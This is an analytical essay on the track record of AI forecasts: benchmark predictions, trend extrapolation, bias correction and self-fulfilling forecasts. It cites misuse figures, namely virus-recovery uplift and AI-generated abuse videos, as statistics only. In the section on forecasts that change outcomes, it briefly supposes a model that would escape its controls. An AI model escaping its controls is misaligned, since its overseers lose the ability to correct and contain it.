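The institute found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, a laboratory skill, compared with people who had only the internet. This makes the government's claim about less skilled attackers more plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried out an attack. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the first half of 2024, though the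 increase may partly reflect how much the charity found rather than how much was made.

Other claims don't use the scale. The assessment says that synthetic media "could" make up "a large proportion" of online content by 2026, which would be true whatever happened. It says that criminals will be "less likely" to use AI to create new kinds of malware, presumably less likely than to use it for fraud, but gives no probability for either. It also says that risks to political systems will become as significant as digital risks by 2025, but nobody has a common measure for harm to an election and harm from a ransomware attack.

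The four claims with clear outcomes have a Brier score of about 0.05, using the middle of each range. This is less impressive than it looks because three of the four events were changes that did not happen. A forecaster who said only that progress would stay fast, open models would stay behind and hacking would still require people would have scored even better on those three. The warnings that matter most to the public, about crime, terrorism and elections, barely affect the score because the government worded them in a way that nobody can check.

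### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate use?

People who follow AI often say that benchmarks improve faster than expected while real use lags behind, and the group forecasts partly support the first claim. Steinhardt's first round, the tournament and the survey for 2025 included 13 forecasts of test results. Nine were too low, two were almost exactly right, and two, on software repairs and altered images, were too high. But seven of the nine underestimates date from 2021 and 2022, when few people had seen what a large language model could do. In the survey for 2025, two of the five medians were clearly too low and one was clearly too high.

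The evidence that forecasters expect AI to spread too quickly is weaker. Hinton, Brin, Musk and Amodei all made this mistake, but their forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong. A forecast in 2016 that radiologists would still have jobs in 2021 would have attracted little attention. The group surveys contain only two clear forecasts about AI's place in society, one about revenue and one about public concern, and they erred in opposite directions.

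Most of the underestimates of benchmark scores come from panels, while most of the overestimates of use come from individuals, often people who were selling the technology. The individuals in Taylor's collection were also too optimistic when they forecast test results. One predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The pattern may therefore reflect who makes bold public statements as much as it reflects the difference between tests and use.

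The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year, and its editors grade their own predictions in the next edition. Of 69 so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. An analysis of the editions from 2018 to 2024, which gave half credit for partly right predictions, scored them at 75% on products, adoption and company behaviour, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance, because they are based on only ten and 16 predictions respectively. The editors think their misses were more often about timing than direction. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the trade war between the US and China, and marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre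 of American export controls. Other predictions they marked wrong, such as a wave of mergers among chip companies, had not come true at all.

Revenue is the strongest exception to the idea that use lags behind. The 421 respondents and Cotra both greatly underestimated it, and even *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's. Revenue can grow quickly without many jobs disappearing, since a company can pay for an AI subscription and keep all its staff. The forecasts that were clearly too high were mostly about AI replacing people or operating in the physical world, including Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's about robotaxis and Kokotajlo's about chip factories.

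### Experts, trained forecasters and trend lines

In the tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38. Steinhardt informally ranked forecasters on MATH and MMLU, placing the Metaculus crowd and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The tournament had asked only about 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 he had to judge its participants by comparing their forecasts with Metaculus's.

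The superforecasters' greater scepticism about AI has since disappeared, at least on programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Long-term expectations don't seem to matter much for the accuracy of one-year forecasts. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

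Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The group median was much more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

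Trend lines have a more mixed record on AI alone. Extending Epoch's index from 2025 gives a figure for September 2026 within a point of the actual one. For revenue, many respondents to the survey for 2025 assumed growth of two to three times a year. Even the higher rate, applied to the correct starting value, gives only $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. The task horizon grew faster than its long-run trend, and Cotra's forecast was above that trend but still too low. MATH had hardly any trend to extend in 2021. The Hypermind forecasters were 38 points too low for June 2022, but they still came closer than the simplest rule, assuming no change, which would have given 6.9%.

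## What past accuracy does and does not justify

A common argument for trusting short-term forecasts about AI runs as follows:

1. Technology forecasts with short lead times have been more accurate than those with long ones.
2. Forecasts about general-purpose AI belong to the same class.
3. Short-term forecasts about general-purpose AI therefore deserve more trust than long-term ones.

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) cited Mullins's 2012 study as evidence that short-term and quantitative forecasts tend to be more accurate, and other work as evidence that AI predictions based on a model generally do better than those based on intuition. He did not claim that any AI forecast was reliable. He wanted researchers to build explicit models of AI progress that include hardware, software and the work people do to fit a system to a task. In his view, a system that needs a graduate student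 to adapt it to every new use represents less progress than an equally good one that non-experts can set up.

In the first Tauri study, 38% of forecasts for one to five years ahead succeeded under the 30% rule, compared with 14% of those for 11 to 30 years ahead. This record justifies more confidence in short-term forecasts than in long-term ones, but it does not justify assuming that a short-term forecast is probably right, since most of them failed.

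### Which past cases resemble AI

The second premise is harder to defend, because general-purpose AI resembles several kinds of technology whose forecasts have very different records.

Computing is the most encouraging comparison, because Albright found that Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best there. AI forecasting has had a similar success. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess had an accepted rating scale and a clear target. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most other AI forecasts did badly because they were about "human-level" intelligence, which nobody knew how to measure.

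Earlier AI booms are much less encouraging. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a cycle of "springs" and "winters", in which enthusiasm and funding grow until progress stalls, then dry up. During the boom in driverless cars, even many short-range forecasts were too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, list 31 forecasts of when such cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023. They judge 27 too optimistic and leave four undecided. At least 19 of the 27 predicted arrival within five years. The list is not a fair sample, since they compiled it to show how often early demonstrations mislead people. They also accept that some forecasts would count as correct if a pilot taxi service were enough.

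The history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies is more useful for forecasting AI's effects than its development. It gives a reason to expect those effects to be delayed while companies reorganise, but it is almost no help in predicting next year's benchmark scores.

Forecasters can easily pick a comparison that supports what they already believe. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes a procedure that makes this harder. At least five experts list as many similar cases as they can, rate how similar each one is, and match each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. A rule fixed beforehand then turns their answers into a forecast, for example by adopting the outcome of the case rated most similar.

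Even within one industry, a trend in one quantity may not carry over to another. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses this example to criticise long-range extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond note, however, that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, is about the same as it was in 1890. Someone who infers from AI's rising test scores that jobs will disappear at a similar rate takes the same kind of risk as Adams.

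### Two years in a fast-moving field

Five years may be too long to count as "short-term" in AI. Most of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied got 2% to 10% cheaper a year, while AI's task horizon is doubling every four months by recent estimates. A two-year forecast about AI could therefore be as hard as a ten-year forecast about a technology that improves more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond's data allow a rough comparison. They found that faster-improving technologies also tend to improve less steadily. If *r* is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of a technology's cost, their fitted line puts the typical yearly shock at

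$$\sigma \approx 0.02 + 0.76\,r$$

The table applies this to forecasts two years ahead, based on five past yearly changes. The slow technology gets cheaper at about the rate of solar panels, and the fast one at about the rate of transistors.

| | Slow (*r* = 0.10) | Fast (*r* = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yearly shock | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Typical error in the cost | factor of 1.17 | factor of 1.95 |
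| Typical error in the date | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

The typical error in a forecast of the slow technology's cost would reach a factor of 1.95 only at a lead time of about 13 years. But errors in the predicted date are about the same for both technologies. If AI behaves like these technologies, predicting how capable models will be in two years is effectively a long-term forecast, while predicting when they will reach a given level is still a short-term one.

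However, no technology in the sample improved as fast as the task horizon. The fastest, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost. Applying the fitted line to AI therefore means extrapolating to a faster rate of improvement, and from costs to a different kind of quantity.

### What six years of data can support

Suppose a forecaster has one measurement of the best model for each of the last six years, which gives five yearly changes. Under the random-walk model, the typical error at a lead time of *t* years, relative to the error one year ahead, is

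$$\sqrt{\frac{t + t^2/5}{1 + 1/5}}$$

The typical forecast error, measured in natural logarithms, is twice as large at three years as at one year, and five times as large at ten. So if a one-year forecast is typically off by 0.2, or a factor of about 1.2, a ten-year forecast is typically off by 1.0, or a factor of about 2.7.

These figures are probably too low. The simple rule treats each year's shock as independent, but Farmer and Lafond matched the real errors best by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the following year. With that assumption, the typical error is 2.5 times as large at three years as at one year, and 6.6 times as large at ten.

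Both versions assume that the average rate of progress stays the same. Suppose task horizons have doubled every seven months for five years, then start doubling every four months the day after the forecast. The forecast will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14 after three. Updating the forecast corrects this only slowly, because a year later four of the last five yearly changes still come from the old trend. The five-year average would then imply a doubling time of about six months.

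Farmer and Lafond found several trend changes in their data, but judged them too small and rare to make forecasting useless. Using a longer history also reduced the errors, which suggests that most trends were fairly stable. But Farmer and Lafond had first excluded 13 of 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. One was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the start of each record could not have known which technologies to exclude.

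The National Research Council warns that extrapolation becomes less useful when the forces behind a trend change substantially. AI developers have recently moved much of their effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so this warning applies to AI more than to most technologies in the sample.

### Many forecasts of one trend

A long list of AI forecasts may contain only a few independent tests, as with the four related questions in the tournament of 2022.

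One forecasting method assumes that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and another that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two on past data and reports that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between two such methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

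If the errors of *n* forecasts have an average correlation of *ρ*, they reveal as much about the forecasters' average error as this many independent forecasts:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the 13 group forecasts of AI test results had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, an illustrative figure, they would provide about as much evidence as two independent forecasts, and a thousand more of the same kind would add almost nothing. The list of driverless-car forecasts has the same weakness, since 22 of the 27 that failed date from 2012 to 2022, and Tesla's chief executive made seven of them.

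### Whether, when and with what effect

Fye and colleagues found that, for technology in general, experts are better at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are better at predicting when. If the same is true of AI, claims about whether general-purpose models will lead to some development should rest more on expert judgment, and claims about its timing more on quantitative forecasts.

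The claim that these models will displace specialised systems is mainly about whether something will happen. It depends on how well learning transfers, what customers need and what adaptation costs. People who build and buy the systems may understand these factors better than a trend line can show. But Drexler and Barnett both knew the field well and expected different outcomes, and a general finding about experts doesn't help anyone choose between them. Mullins's later study also casts some doubt on that finding.

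A claim about pace is a claim about when something will happen, so it should usually start from a measured trend. An expert can improve on the trend by noticing that a test is almost saturated or that a developer has changed its methods.

Forecasting an effect by a given date requires judging both whether it will ever happen and when. Take the forecast that by 2030 some hospitals will let a program read routine scans without a radiologist. Whether they ever do depends on doctors, insurers and courts, while the timing depends partly on error rates and costs, which forecasters can measure and extrapolate. If the chance that it ever happens is 70%, and the chance that it happens by 2030 if it happens at all is 40%, the forecast should be 28%. Someone who knows only about neural networks could estimate part of the timing but has no special authority on whether hospitals will ever make the change.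 Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists made much the same mistake of relying on technical expertise to predict what hospitals would do.

### Correcting for past errors

Most forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 and 2022 were too low. One could correct for this by raising later forecasts by the average past error. In the first round of Steinhardt's contest, the four forecasts were too low by 11.6 points on average. To show how this correction would have worked, the table adds 11.6 points to each of the four percentage forecasts in the survey for 2025.

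| Benchmark | Original forecast | Corrected forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 73.6% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 51.6% | 40.7% |

The correction improves two forecasts and makes two worse. The average error barely changes, from 10.1 points to 9.8. Many survey respondents had probably already raised their estimates because they knew earlier forecasters had been too cautious, so the correction would adjust for the same error twice.

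Correcting new forecasts for past errors works best when those errors have a common cause that is still present. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, so tripling each new forecast would have helped. But Fye and colleagues found no general tendency to predict too early or too late, so no single correction suits every technology. The direction of the errors can also change quickly. Cotra was too optimistic about most benchmarks for 2025 and then too cautious about the task horizon, so lowering her second forecast to make up for the first would have made it worse.

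When only a few independent errors are available, a partial correction is safer. Suppose forecasters' lasting biases are typically about 10 points, and individual errors vary around them by about 20. On standard assumptions, the best correction is the average past error multiplied by

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 20^2/n}$$

With 13 independent errors, the forecaster should make 76% of the full correction. If the 13 errors provide only as much information as two independent ones, the share falls to 33%.

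When past forecasts were too low, widening the ranges is often better than raising the next forecast. The misses on MATH and MMLU in 2022 were good evidence that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, but forecasters couldn't tell from them which way the next error would go.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some technology forecasts come true partly because people believe them. In the 1960s Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was following a smooth curve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the curve predicted progress so well that the Semiconductor Industry Association included it in its official roadmap. Companies could then work towards it as a target. Some of the accuracy of computing forecasts may therefore come from this coordination, and other fields could not expect the same accuracy without it.

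Scaling laws may help bring about the progress they predict, because they attract investment in larger models. This improves forecasts about compute and average performance more than forecasts about jobs, since investors can fund larger models but can't directly fund the reorganisation of an economy.

Other forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. Vanston, the chairman of the forecasting company Technology Futures, argues that this often happens to the best forecasts. If a developer shelves a model after reading that it will probably escape its controls, the forecast was valuable but will receive a poor Brier score. Overly optimistic forecasts can also slow the progress they predict, if disappointed funders withdraw. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who worried that a failure of driverless cars could end funding for everything connected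 with AI.

Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by making their forecasts conditional. For example, a forecaster who predicts that "if no leading developer pauses training for more than a month, the best score will exceed 80% by June" does not have to estimate the effect of a longer pause, because the forecast is not scored if one occurs.

### "Impossible" and "almost here"

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke warned experts against declaring things impossible. In his essay "Hazards of Prophecy" he blamed wrongly doing so on failures of nerve and imagination. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of a 1920 *New York Times* editorial that said spaceflight could not work because a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against. The newspaper retracted the claim in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the Moon.

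But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders contrast Clarke's warning with an equally long record of premature promises, including flying cars, moon bases and cures for cancer. Clarke himself made premature predictions in his timetable of future inventions, where he expected fusion power and weather control by 2020. He was more accurate about translating machines, and he did not expect AI to surpass people until 2080.

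Clarke's examples are a good reason to doubt anyone who says that general-purpose models will *never* do a certain job, because showing this would require ruling out every way of doing it, including those that nobody has thought of. They are a much weaker reason to believe that models will do the job within two years, since a forecaster would have to rule out every obstacle to show that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise against extreme confidence unless there is a strong argument for it, such as a law of physics. Their own forecast is hard to reconcile with this advice. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps to estimate a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They concede that multiplying so many probabilities almost always gives a low number, but say that they chose each one on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Even so,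 small errors compound, and reducing each step's chance of failure by a quarter would raise the result to 2.9%, about seven times their estimate.

### Forecasts that people can use

For their 2020 research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts which questions about forecasting AI mattered most. Fifteen replied, and 12 of them rated the proposed questions for importance and feasibility. The highest priorities included checking old forecasts, finding better measures of progress and making forecasts useful for decisions. The experts generally preferred statistical methods but thought human judgment could improve them.

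The simplest way to improve a forecast is to shorten its lead time, which sometimes requires changing the decision it informs. A bank that signs a five-year contract for an AI system needs a five-year forecast, but it would need only a one-year forecast if it could leave after a year. Some people can also forecast further ahead than others. According to Open Philanthropy, ordinary participants in a large forecasting tournament about world events did no better than chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead.

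Forecasters should also state probabilities and say when someone will check them. Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. An energy company can use that figure to decide how much to spend on protection against high prices. Open Philanthropy's review found no sign that the people who made even the best-known long-range forecasts had ever checked their accuracy, and without such checks they had little reason to be careful.

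A forecast should change whenever important evidence arrives. Prediction markets make this easy, because people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price moves as they learn more. A company without a market can review its probabilities every quarter and after each major model release. It should keep the old versions so it can later check whether the revisions made the forecast more accurate.

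Some decisions can't wait for a better forecast. A power station for data centres takes years to build and may run for decades, so a minister needs scenarios with rough probabilities as well as a central estimate. The National Research Council suggests working back from each possible future to find early signs that it is approaching. If AI progress slows, for example, developers might cancel data centres before benchmark scores level off. The minister could build the station in stages and check for cancellations before paying for the next stage.
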